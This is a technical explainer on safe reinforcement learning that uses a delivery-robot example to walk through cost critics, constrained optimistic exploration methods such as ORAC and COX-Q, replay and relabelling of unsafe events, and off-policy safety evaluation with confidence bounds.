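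Errors can also cancel out in an average. A critic whose predictions are 5 too high in corridors and 5 too low at doorways may look accurate overall, but the policy will take too much risk at doorways, where the robot tends to hit boxes. The engineer can find this error by grouping states by type and comparing each prediction with the discounted cost recorded from that state onwards.

More episodes let the check detect smaller biases. If the discounted cost per episode has a standard deviation of 5, the average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.5, which is small enough to reveal a bias of 2 but not one of 0.5. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.16.

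Running 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each takes 100,000 steps, a tenth of a million-step training run. The engineer can use the latest training episodes instead if the current policy collected them without extra exploration noise. If the policy might be dangerous, the engineer can run the check in a simulator or with a safety filter. With a filter, the rollouts measure the safety cost of the policy and filter together, so the check works only for a critic that estimates the cost of the same combination.

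## Keeping exploration within the cost limit

A critic that passes this check gives the right cost for the target policy. But in off-policy training the behaviour policy controls the robot, and constraining the target policy does not constrain the behaviour policy, so the engineer has to keep both safe.

Suppose the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 1 metre per second, with a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The target policy drives at 0.9 metres per second. To explore, the engineer adds random noise to the speed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot now exceeds 1 metre per second on about 16% of its steps, so a training episode has a cost of about 159. An accurate cost critic still predicts zero cost for the target policy, so the Lagrange multiplier falls.

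Plain SAC has a similar gap because its target policy is random. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) note in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* that engineers typically deploy only the average action of such a policy. In on-policy training, one cost curve describes both training and testing, as long as the test keeps the policy's randomness.

An engineer has to record the cost of training separately from the cost of test runs to see the gap between them. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, recommends measuring the cost rate, which is the total cost of all training steps divided by the number of steps. A rate of 0.02 in 1,000-step episodes means that the average training episode had a cost of 20. The paper concedes that this measure hides some problems. A run whose episodes alternate between costs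 of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that stays at 25, and a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous beginning.

### Optimistic exploration

With random noise, the agent tries actions in all directions equally, including those that earlier policies have already covered. With optimistic exploration, it instead tries actions that might be better than it currently estimates.

SAC uses the lower of two critics' reward estimates, which discourages the policy from trying actions for which the estimates differ. Suppose both critics estimate 11 for the robot's current speed, but one estimates 10 for a faster speed and the other estimates 14. The lower estimates are 11 for the current speed and 10 for the faster one, so the policy keeps the current speed and may never collect the data that would show which estimate for the faster speed was more accurate.

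Ciosek and colleagues add a separate exploration policy that scores each action by an upper bound equal to the mean of the two estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, the faster speed scores 14 and the robot tries it. The target policy still trains on a cautious estimate, so the upper bound affects only which data the robot collects.

The exploration policy has the same spread as the target policy but a different mean:

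$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \sqrt{2\delta}\;\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\sqrt{g^\top \Sigma_T\, g}} .$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\Sigma_T$ are the mean and covariance of the target policy's action, $g$ is the gradient of the upper bound with respect to the action, and $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the two policies. If speed is the only action, the mean shifts by $\sqrt{2\delta}$ standard deviations, which is one standard deviation at $\delta = 0.5$. Suppose the target policy has a mean speed of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the upper bound increases with speed, this shift raises the robot's average speed to 1.0, and it exceeds the speed limit on half of its steps.

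Ciosek and colleagues say that the KL limit keeps learning stable and makes catastrophic actions less likely. But it limits only the distance from the target policy, and a small change in speed can break a safety limit.

### Optimism about cost

ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic) extends this kind of exploration to account for cost. Its exploration policy moves towards actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on tail cost, $Q_c^{\text{LB}}$. The algorithm computes this lower bound quantile by quantile, as the cost critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

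The overly cautious robot in the earlier example avoided a route with a mean cost estimate of 20 and a standard deviation of 12. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 8, which is under the limit of 25, so ORAC's exploration policy could take the route and collect the missing data. The same optimistic adjustment could also lead the robot to take a route whose true cost is 40.

The weight on cost depends on the state and the action:

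$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - Q_c^{\text{LB}})\big) .$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $d = 25$, the weight is 1.5 at a lower bound of 26, and zero at 24.5 or below.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tests ORAC in a small maze. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The limit is 5 for the worst 5% of episodes. With a guard present 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average but exceeds the limit in the worst 5% of episodes, so the long path is correct. WCSAC found the long path in 60% of ten training runs, and ORAC found it in all of them. With a guard present 10% of the time, WCSAC found it in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%.

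The gains were smaller on the usual navigation tasks. With a cost limit of 10 on the worst half of episodes, ORAC earned 34.2 on Point Goal 1 and WCSAC earned 33.8. On Point Button 1, ORAC earned slightly less than WCSAC, but its tail cost was 9.6, compared with 11.9 for WCSAC. These figures come from test episodes after training. According to the paper, ORAC aims for safe policies at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration.

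### How COX-Q chooses a direction

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning) to apply the same limit $d$ to data collection. COX-Q shifts the target policy's mean action, choosing first the direction of the shift and then its length. It uses the gradients of the reward's upper bound ($g_r$), the cost's lower bound ($g_c$), and the mean predicted cost ($g_m$).

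If the predicted cost is within the limit, the exploration policy follows $g_r$ alone. (The paper's pseudocode uses $g_r - \lambda g_c$ here instead, so an engineer who reimplements the method has to choose.) If the predicted cost is over the limit, the starting direction is $g = g_r - \lambda g_c$. This weighted sum can still raise the cost or lower the reward, so the algorithm checks both:

$$g_r^\top \Sigma_T\, g \ge 0, \qquad g_c^\top \Sigma_T\, g \le 0 .$$

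If either condition fails, the gradients conflict, and COX-Q moves to the nearest direction that satisfies both.

Suppose the robot controls its speed and turn rate, and $\Sigma_T$ is the identity matrix. Let $g_r = (3, 1)$, $g_c = (2, -1)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The starting direction is $(2, 1.5)$. Its product with $g_c$ is 2.5, so moving that way would raise the cost. COX-Q subtracts the part that points along $g_c$:

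$$g^* = (2, 1.5) - \frac{2.5}{5}\,(2, -1) = (1, 2) .$$

The new direction has a dot product of zero with $g_c$ and 5 with $g_r$. To first order, it raises the reward estimate without changing the cost estimate, because the robot speeds up less and turns more.

A large multiplier causes the opposite conflict. At $\lambda = 4$, the starting direction is $(-5, 5)$, which lowers the reward. The correction gives $(-2, 6)$, which lowers the cost and leaves the reward unchanged. Without the correction, the robot might become safer by no longer doing its task.

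### How COX-Q chooses the step length

The direction check uses an optimistic lower bound on cost, so the mean prediction can still rise along $g^*$. Let $s = g_m^\top \Sigma_T\, g^*$ be the predicted rise per unit of step, $r = d - Q_c^{\text{mean}}$ the room left under the limit, and $\eta$ the longest step that the KL limit allows. COX-Q uses the step length

$$\eta^* = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } s < 0 \\ \min(\eta,\, r/s) & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

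The table applies this rule with a limit of 10 and $\eta = 0.8$.

| Predicted cost before the step | Rise per unit of step | Step length | Predicted cost after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 11.0 |
| 11 | −2 | 0.8 | 9.4 |

When the predicted cost is 9, a full step would raise it to 10.6, so COX-Q shortens the step to $1/2 = 0.5$. When the predicted cost is already 11 and the step length is zero, the robot still draws an action from the unshifted target policy, and the predicted cost remains 11.

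Each prediction also accounts for only one exploratory action, followed by the target policy, although the robot explores again at the next step. Suppose the target policy has an expected cost of 8 per 400-step episode and every exploratory action adds 0.02. Each action passes the check against a limit of 10, but the expected cost of the whole episode is 16.

COX-Q therefore also adjusts the maximum step using measured costs. It averages the cost of recent transitions in the replay buffer, nearly all of which come from the current exploration policy or close predecessors, and compares this average with the cost limit per step. A limit of 10 per 400-step episode, for example, is 0.025 per step. COX-Q lowers $\delta$, which shortens the longest possible step, when the average is over the limit, and raises $\delta$ towards a ceiling when it is under. PPO-Lagrangian also reacts to measured cost,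 but it adjusts the weight on cost in the policy update, whereas COX-Q adjusts how far the robot explores.

The printed formula for this adjustment appears to have the wrong sign. It minimises $\delta\,(d - \bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the recent average cost, which would shrink the step when costs are low. Li and colleagues describe the opposite behaviour, which also makes more sense.

COX-Q counters the underestimation of cost by pooling the predictions of several quantile critics and dropping some of the lowest cost values before it computes the training target.

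### Results on speed limits and navigation

Li and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds on four simulated robots with speed limits and on five navigation tasks. On the speed tasks, COX-Q learned faster than the on-policy methods and soon had test costs close to zero. Its training cost stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training. The off-policy baselines had higher training costs on one or more tasks.

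It is unclear how strict this test is, because the paper gives the limit as 5 per episode in the main text and 25 in the appendix. The baselines' safety is also hard to judge from the humanoid robot results, because none of the baselines learned to walk fast enough to reach the speed threshold.

The navigation tasks had a cost limit of 10 per episode. COX-Q matched or exceeded the reward of the other off-policy methods, and clearly exceeded it on Car Button 1, Car Button 2 and Point Push 1. The on-policy methods stayed within the limit but achieved much less reward. COX-Q's training and test costs exceeded the limit early in training but ended below it.

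To separate the effect of exploration from that of the critics, Li and colleagues also tested two other versions with the quantile critics, one without optimistic exploration and one with ORAC's exploration. The critics accounted for most of the gain in reward. On the speed tasks, both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the training cost, but COX-Q kept it under the limit. On the navigation tasks, all three versions performed similarly. The reward and cost gradients in those tasks conflicted on fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and on fewer than 2% in Point Push 1, so COX-Q rarely had to correct the direction.

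### Unsafe events in simulated driving

The driving tests used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles react to the learner's car. The car had 60 seconds to overtake a slow vehicle on a highway, or to turn left through traffic at an intersection or T-junction without traffic lights. A collision, leaving the road or driving into the opposite lane incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. The cost limit was 0.01, which allows one such event in 1,000 episodes.

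Li and colleagues trained each method once, with the same random seed, for 512,000 steps and tested it in 2,000 runs. The on-policy method was PPO with a PID multiplier. The ORAC variant used the same kind of quantile critics as COX-Q. The table shows the number of collisions and departures from the road during training, excluding the first 5,120 steps.

| Scenario and measure | PPO with PID | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC variant | COX-Q |
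|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking, unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Overtaking, test collisions | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking, test timeouts | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection, unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Intersection, test collisions | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| Intersection, test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
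| T-junction, unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| T-junction, test collisions | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction, test timeouts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |

In the intersection scenario, PPO caused 9.8 unsafe events per 1,000 training steps, the ORAC variant 7.1, SAC-Lagrangian 3.5, COX-Q 2.2 and CAL 1.5. PPO, the only on-policy method, caused the most unsafe events in every scenario.

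Training and test costs can match and still both be high. At any point in training, PPO's policy causes as many accidents as it would in a test, but it improves slowly per step because PPO discards each batch of data after a few passes. If an on-policy learner's accident rate falls steadily from 14 to 6 per 1,000 steps over 500,000 steps, it averages 10 per 1,000 steps and causes 5,000 accidents during training.

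Suppose an off-policy learner's target policy improves from 14 accidents per 1,000 steps to 1 in the first 100,000 steps and then stays at 1, while exploration adds 1 accident per 1,000 steps throughout. The target policy accounts for 750 accidents in the first 100,000 steps and 400 in the remaining 400,000, and exploration adds 500, for a total of 1,650. The behaviour policy has twice the accident rate of the target policy for most of the run, yet the off-policy learner causes a third as many accidents as the on-policy learner. Ending episodes after an accident widens such differences, because a car that crashes early starts another risky episode sooner.

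PPO was also trained for fewer steps than usual. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) chose off-policy algorithms for their driving software partly because an earlier library of on-policy methods needed tens of millions of interactions. With tens of millions of steps, PPO might have reached a safer final policy, but it would also have had more accidents during training.

CAL, which estimates cost cautiously, had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios, but more collisions in testing. At the intersection, COX-Q had 384 more unsafe events in training than CAL. In testing, it had 14 collisions and road departures to CAL's 24, a difference of one per 200 runs. If every event were equally harmful and these rates held in use, COX-Q would need about 77,000 runs after deployment to offset its extra training events. In a simulator, the training events would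 do no harm, and COX-Q would be the better choice.

The comparison with the ORAC variant is the best test of the exploration rule, since both methods used quantile critics. COX-Q roughly halved the training events when overtaking and at the T-junction, and cut them by more than two-thirds at the intersection. It also avoided most of the timeouts. When overtaking, the ORAC variant had 97 collisions, about the same as COX-Q's 99, but it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 runs. However, Li and colleagues did not run the quantile critics without optimistic exploration in the driving tasks, so these results do not show whether optimism itself was worthwhile.

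The cost limit in these tests was so low that the predicted cost stayed above it during training, so the length rule allowed either a full step or none. Li and colleagues also switched off COX-Q's adjustment based on recent costs because it would have reduced exploration to zero.

Each method was trained with only one seed, so the results are weak evidence about the methods; another seed might have produced a much better or worse policy. The 2,000 test runs measure the trained policies fairly well, but not the variation between training runs. Even for these particular policies, the difference between 12 and 18 collisions at the intersection could be chance, since its standard error is about 5.5. The difference between 12 and 183 is too large to be chance in the test runs, but it could still depend on the training seed.

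### Errors in the cost critic early in training

COX-Q needs a reasonably accurate cost critic to choose a safe step. Suppose the limit is 10 and an action's true expected cost is 12, but the critic predicts 4. If the predicted cost rises by 2 per unit of step, a step of 3 would appear to stay within the limit, so the rule allows the maximum step of 0.8. Such errors are likely early in training because the critic has been trained on few accidents.

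On the navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the critics underestimated cost early on, and both training and test costs exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation was the main obstacle on these tasks, more than the exploration rule. The adjustment based on recent costs can respond to such errors, but only after the robot has incurred the resulting costs.

Disagreement between the critics may not give a warning either. Li and colleagues say that pooling the quantiles makes the critics learn similarly, which may reduce their disagreement about unfamiliar actions. If all the critics produce the same wrong estimate, the upper and lower bounds are equal and the algorithm treats that estimate as certain.

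Delaying the use of a new critic does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues include Recovery RL, in which a separate recovery policy takes control when a risk critic predicts danger. They train the risk critic for a warm-up period of 20% of training before they let it trigger the recovery policy. This avoids meaningless interventions, but the recovery policy cannot protect the car during the period when it has learned least.

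If even the first training episodes have to be safe, the robot needs a safe policy from the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds up the cost during each rollout and switches to such a policy when the cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of what the safe policy would still add, could exceed the limit if exploration continued. For example, if the limit is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 6, and the safe policy could add up to 3, exploration can add at most 1 more.

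Under the paper's assumptions, this rule keeps every training episode within the limit with high probability. COX-Q doesn't have this guarantee, but it doesn't need a safe policy in advance. A warehouse may already have a slow, hand-written controller that can serve as the safe policy, but for a new walking robot, finding one may be as hard as solving the original task.

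## Resampling, relabelling and testing with stored data

The better a learner keeps to its cost limit, the fewer unsafe events it records, but its cost critic needs those events to learn what to avoid. An on-policy learner discards them after each update. A learner that stores its data can replay unsafe events more often and recompute their costs when the safety rule changes. Engineers can also use the stored data to estimate how safe a new policy is before running it.

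### Replaying rare unsafe events

Suppose the delivery robot's replay buffer holds 1,000,000 transitions, of which 500 have a safety cost. A random batch of 256 contains 0.128 of them on average, and only about 12% of batches contain any. These buffer and batch sizes are typical. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses them in most of its experiments, but trains its safety critic on larger batches of 1,000. In this example, about 39% of those larger batches would contain at least one transition with a safety cost.

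In stratified sampling, an engineer can keep the unsafe transitions in a separate store and fill 10% of every batch from it. About 26 transitions in each batch are then unsafe, which is 200 times the natural share.

As in the earlier example of replayed accidents, this biases the critic's estimate if outcomes are random. Suppose driving fast through a doorway causes a collision 1% of the time. Collisions now appear 200 times as often as they should and harmless passages 0.9 times as often, so the critic learns a collision probability of about 69%.

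The repair is to multiply each transition's contribution to the update by its natural share divided by its share in the batch:

$$w_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{0.0005}{0.10} = 0.005, \qquad w_{\text{safe}} = \frac{0.9995}{0.90} \approx 1.11 .$$

With these weights, the critic's estimate returns to 1%. The resampling still helps, because unsafe transitions now contribute to every batch instead of one batch in eight. Their average total weight per batch is the same as before, since 25.6 transitions with a weight of 0.005 add up to 0.128. If all unsafe transitions produce gradients of similar size, the variance they add to each update falls by a factor of about 200.

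However, resampling cannot add new accidents. The learner draws each of the 500 unsafe transitions about once every 20 updates, compared with once every 3,900 under uniform sampling. A large network may memorise those collisions instead of learning what they have in common.

### Replay by surprise

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, choose transitions by how wrong the critic was about them. The priority $p_i$ of a transition is the size of the critic's latest error on it, plus a small constant. With $N$ transitions in the buffer, the probability of drawing transition $i$ and its correcting weight are

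$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta} .$$

Sampling is uniform at $\alpha = 0$, and the weights fully correct the bias from non-uniform sampling at $\beta = 1$. The method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

A random accident always produces a large error in the critic, even when the critic's estimate is right. At the doorway, a critic that correctly predicts a 1% chance of a collision has an error of 0.99 after a collision and 0.01 after a harmless passage. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.6$, the learner draws each collision about 16 times as often as each harmless passage. Without weights, the estimate would settle at about 5.4%. The paper's starting value of $\beta = 0.4$ would bring it down to 3.3%, and $\beta = 1$ would bring it down to the correct 1%.

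Schaul and colleagues increase $\beta$ so that it reaches 1 only at the end of training, because they expect a small bias to matter little while the policy is still changing. This argument is less convincing for a cost critic, because updates to the Lagrange multiplier depend on the difference between the critic's estimate and a fixed limit throughout training. An engineer therefore has good reason to set $\beta$ to 1 from the start.

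### Leaving out the weights

A model that only has to detect danger can be trained without the correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with PPO. A separate safety critic predicts whether the robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure such as a fall, and a filter uses that prediction to correct the robot's actions. As the policy improves, failures become rare, and the critic could lose its ability to predict them. The researchers therefore keep safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each.

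*Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) uses batches that are half collisions and half safe trips. Early in training, the car acts almost at random and collides so often that a model trained on the raw data could make the policy too cautious. The fixed share keeps the batches from containing too many collisions early on and too few later.

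When each batch contains fixed shares of failures and safe transitions, the model's output is no longer a real probability. Ju and colleagues give less weight to failures that lie further ahead, but their loss has no weight that corrects for the fixed shares. If half of each batch came from 500 failures and half from a million safe transitions, a state with a true risk of 0.05% would get a predicted risk of about 50%. The output still ranks states by danger, so an engineer can use it to tune a filter's threshold, but can't use it to check a cost limit.

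The same distortion changes the values that a cost critic learns. *Replay For Safety* proves that Q-learning with biased replay still converges if the replay probabilities approach fixed values. However, the learned values are then correct for a different environment, because the biased replay has in effect changed the rewards and transitions.

### Recomputing costs when the rule changes

Suppose the warehouse lowers the robot's speed limit from 1.0 to 0.8 metres per second. A step at 0.9 used to have no cost, and now it has a cost of 1. If the buffer holds the robot's speed $v$, the engineer can relabel every stored transition:

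$$c_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v > 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The states, actions and next states remain correct because the new rule does not change how the robot moves. The engineer then retrains the cost critic on the new costs.

Suppose the speed limit drops from 1.0 to 0.8. An episode with 20 steps above 1.0 and 300 steps between 0.8 and 1.0 now has a cost of 320 instead of 20, so a policy that met a cost limit of 25 no longer does. PPO-Lagrangian discards its old batches, so it has to run this policy again to measure the new cost, and a batch of 20 such episodes contains 6,400 steps above the new speed limit. An off-policy learner can relabel its stored data and start learning to slow down before the robot's next trip.

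If the buffer holds only the old costs, the engineer can relabel only part of it. An old cost of 1 means a speed above 1.0, which also breaks the new limit. An old cost of 0 is ambiguous because the speed could have been 0.9 or 0.3. If the warehouse instead raised the limit to 1.2, the zeros would remain valid but the ones would become uncertain. The log should therefore include raw quantities that a future rule might use, such as peak speed within each step, contact force and the distance to the nearest person. Storing the reward separately from any safety penalty also helps.

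Learners that train to reach many different goals also compute rewards after collection. *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) describes a method that computes the reward after selecting a goal, so it does not store a reward at collection.

A rule can also depend on earlier events, for example a ban on driving near people for more than three seconds. The buffer must then store whole sequences, or a summary of the history with each transition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trains a model that predicts safety from such a summary. Once trained, the model can add summaries and safety predictions to transitions already in the buffer. The paper's algorithm still updates the Lagrange multiplier only from recent data, because that update requires states the current policy visits.

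Relabelling needs extra care when the rule for ending an episode changes. If the new rule stops the robot at its first violation, the critic's target must not include any cost after that point. If the old rule stopped the robot, the buffer has no data on what would have happened next.

### What relabelling cannot repair

Relabelling changes the costs assigned to recorded actions but adds no information about actions the robot never took. If the old policies always drove through corridors at 0.9 to 1.0 metres per second, the relabelled data show that these speeds now break the rule. They do not show how long deliveries take at 0.7 metres per second, or whether the robot blocks people behind it at that speed.

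A safety filter can leave a similar gap. Suppose the filter always blocked speeds above 1.0 and the warehouse raises the limit to 1.2. The engineer can work out that driving at 1.1 is now within the limit, but no stored transition shows whether the robot slides when it turns at that speed.

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) tests this kind of gap in simulations where some actions are new to the system and the policy's value must not fall below a minimum. A simple method that learns from the logs often broke this constraint when the policy that collected the data was nearly optimal, and a more conservative one often broke it under several other logging policies. The paper's own method never broke it in 30 runs per setting. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a method that fails 5% of the time would have about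 a 21% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure.

### How long a safety record stays valid

In a standard replay buffer, new transitions overwrite the oldest, as *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes, so the buffer's size limits how old the data can get. If the robot has one unsafe event every 2,000 steps, a buffer of a million transitions contains 500 of them. Once the policy has improved to one event every 100,000 steps, the same buffer contains ten. At that rate, a separate store for the latest 500 unsafe events would reach back 50 million steps, or to the start of training if that is more recent.

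The age of stored data matters less for some records than for others, since the cost of a single step stays valid when the policy changes. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) gives an on-policy learner a persistent buffer of recovery actions, each of which took the system from a state above a danger threshold to one below it in a single step. These actions should still work regardless of which policy found them.

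A label such as "fell within the next 50 steps" can go out of date, as can the count of steps to a collision described earlier. Ju and colleagues accept such old labels so that the critic keeps training on rare failures. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) instead trains the safety critic on a small buffer of rollouts by the latest policy, and uses a large buffer of old data only for the policy and its reward critic.

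### Old data for a safety model, fresh data for the policy

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* trains a model on a buffer of recent rollouts to predict how many steps remain before the next costly event. On navigation tasks, the predictions cover the next 80 steps in bins of four. The policy receives the probability of each bin as an input alongside the sensor readings.

In the on-policy version, only this model learns from the buffer, and the policy gradient still uses fresh rollouts. Old data therefore influence what the policy observes, but the recorded actions still come from the current policy, so the importance ratio starts at 1 as it should. The code has to keep the predictions the policy received when it acted, because recomputing them with a newer model would change the action probabilities.

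The extra input is meant to help agents that become too cautious after early accidents. In a small grid world, a Q-learning agent had to cross an island without entering the water. It soon rated every cell as bad and moved back and forth near the start. With the distance to the water as an input, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

The table shows the effect of adding the learned model to CPO, averaged over five seeds. Costs and failures are from training.

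| Task | Performance, CPO | Performance, with safety model | Cost, CPO | Cost, with safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | return 4,154 | return 7,176 | 6,667 failures | 4,797 failures |
| Driving in traffic | 8.8% success | 47% success | 2,715 in total | 1,997 in total |
| Point Goal 1 | return 6.3 | return 11.6 | 16.1 per 1,000 steps | 14.9 per 1,000 steps |
| Point Button 1 | return 0.9 | return 2.2 | 16.4 per 1,000 steps | 15.3 per 1,000 steps |

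The researchers made the same comparison for three other on-policy methods. Average performance rose and average cost fell for all four methods on all four tasks. The size of the gain is less certain, since the 47% success rate in driving has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. On the navigation tasks, the drop in cost was small, and average cost during training stayed above the limit of 10 per episode.

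In an ablation, training the same model only on rollouts of the current policy improved on plain CPO, but including older data improved results further. The researchers attribute the further gain to the wider range of states in the older data and to the model changing less between updates. An estimate of the current policy's chance of an unsafe event did not help, presumably because CPO's cost critic already provides it.

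The model cannot detect dangers beyond its horizon. In the paper's example, a long one-way track ends in an unsafe state. The model would classify the start of the track as safe, although an agent there can no longer avoid the danger.

### Testing a policy before it runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy collected. For safety, an engineer can use it to estimate a policy's cost without running it. If $C_i$ is the total cost of stored episode $i$, the importance-sampling estimate for policy $\pi$ is

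$$\hat J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})} .$$

An episode gets more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the behaviour policy $\mu$ to produce it. The estimate is right on average if data from $\mu$ have full coverage.

An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step, so the weights can vary much more as episodes get longer. Suppose $\mu$ turns left half the time and $\pi$ turns left 66% of the time, in every state. The average squared ratio is then about 1.1 per step, so the average squared weight over 50 steps is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$. The effective sample size is the number of episodes from the new policy that would give a similarly precise estimate. For 10,000 stored episodes, it is roughly $10{,}000/117$, or about 85.

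A typical 50-step episode in this example has a weight of only 0.07. The average weight is 1 because a few episodes have very large weights, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes them. At 100 steps, the 10,000 episodes have an effective sample size of less than one. Estimates from 1,000-step episodes would be as good as those from 50-step episodes only if $\pi$ turned left at most 53.5% of the time.

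An evaluator can reduce the noise by weighting each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. The weights are then modest for costs early in an episode, but not for late accidents. With continuous actions, the variance of the weights can also be infinite. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that this happens for normal distributions when the new policy's variance is at least twice that of the old one.

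### Bounds with a stated confidence

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a lower bound on a policy's return that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method caps the weighted returns at a threshold chosen using a twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so the bound is still valid, and it no longer depends on the largest possible weight.

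They tested the bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard control task, with 100,000 episodes of at most 20 steps and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was around $10^{9.4}$. Their 95% lower bound was 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gave −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the true value cannot be negative.

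A second test used a simulator based on a company's website, in which a policy chose advertisements for each user over 20 steps. The new policy averaged 0.086 clicks per user and the old one 0.0765. Thomas and colleagues needed 2 million user histories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. That was feasible for a website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but few robots will ever collect that much data.

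A safety test needs an upper bound on cost, so this method requires a small change. Capping weighted costs would hide the worst episodes. The evaluator can instead score each episode 1 if it contains no violation and 0 otherwise, then compute a lower bound on the average score.

Scoring safe episodes also means that missing data lowers the new policy's estimated safety. The record from the filtered doorway contains no violations, so the reweighted violation rate is a dangerously misleading zero. The reweighted share of safe passages is only 0.1, because the filter blocked the policy's other proposals. Thomas and colleagues prove that when scores are never negative, missing actions can only lower the expected estimate.

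*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a later paper by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, builds the test into learning. The user sets a minimum performance and a small probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$.

Strict bounds often need more data than is available. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) therefore considers them impractical for robotics and develops approximate bounds using a learned model of the environment. Doubly robust estimators start from a critic's prediction and use importance ratios only to correct its errors. Thomas and Brunskill extend this approach in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and report squared errors often orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods.

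*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that people usually replace strict confidence intervals with normal approximations because the strict ones are too pessimistic. The approximation is risky when accidents are rare. If the data contain no violations, a simple importance-sampling estimate of the violation rate and its standard deviation are both zero, so the approximate interval contains only zero, which would mean the policy is perfectly safe.

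### Fresh test episodes

Running the new policy gives a much simpler test. If it violated the safety rule in 1% of episodes, the chance of 300 episodes without a violation would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. After 300 clean episodes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. This bound does not depend on the length of the episodes or the difference from the old policy, but the test conditions have to match those in which the robot will work. One violation in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

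By comparison, the 10,000 stored episodes that are equivalent to 85 fresh ones could support a bound of roughly 3.5% at best. They are still useful for rejecting bad policies before a robot runs them. Fresh tests of the remaining policies can then stop at the first serious violation. A policy that violates the rule in 20% of its episodes will reach its first violation in five episodes on average.

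### Collecting test data under a cost limit

An evaluator can also choose a separate behaviour policy that makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that under the policy being evaluated, a robot drives fast on 10% of its visits to a doorway, with a reward of 9 and a cost of 1, and slowly on the rest, with a reward of 1 and no cost. The average reward is 1.8, with a variance of 5.76. If the robot drives fast on 20% of its test visits, the reweighted average is still 1.8 but the variance falls to 1.82. Each test visit has twice the expected cost, but the evaluator needs fewer than a third as many visits, so the total expected cost for the same precision falls by 37%.

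Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, look for the behaviour policy $\mu$ with the lowest variance that also satisfies

$$J_c(\mu) \le (1+\epsilon)\,J_c(\pi) .$$

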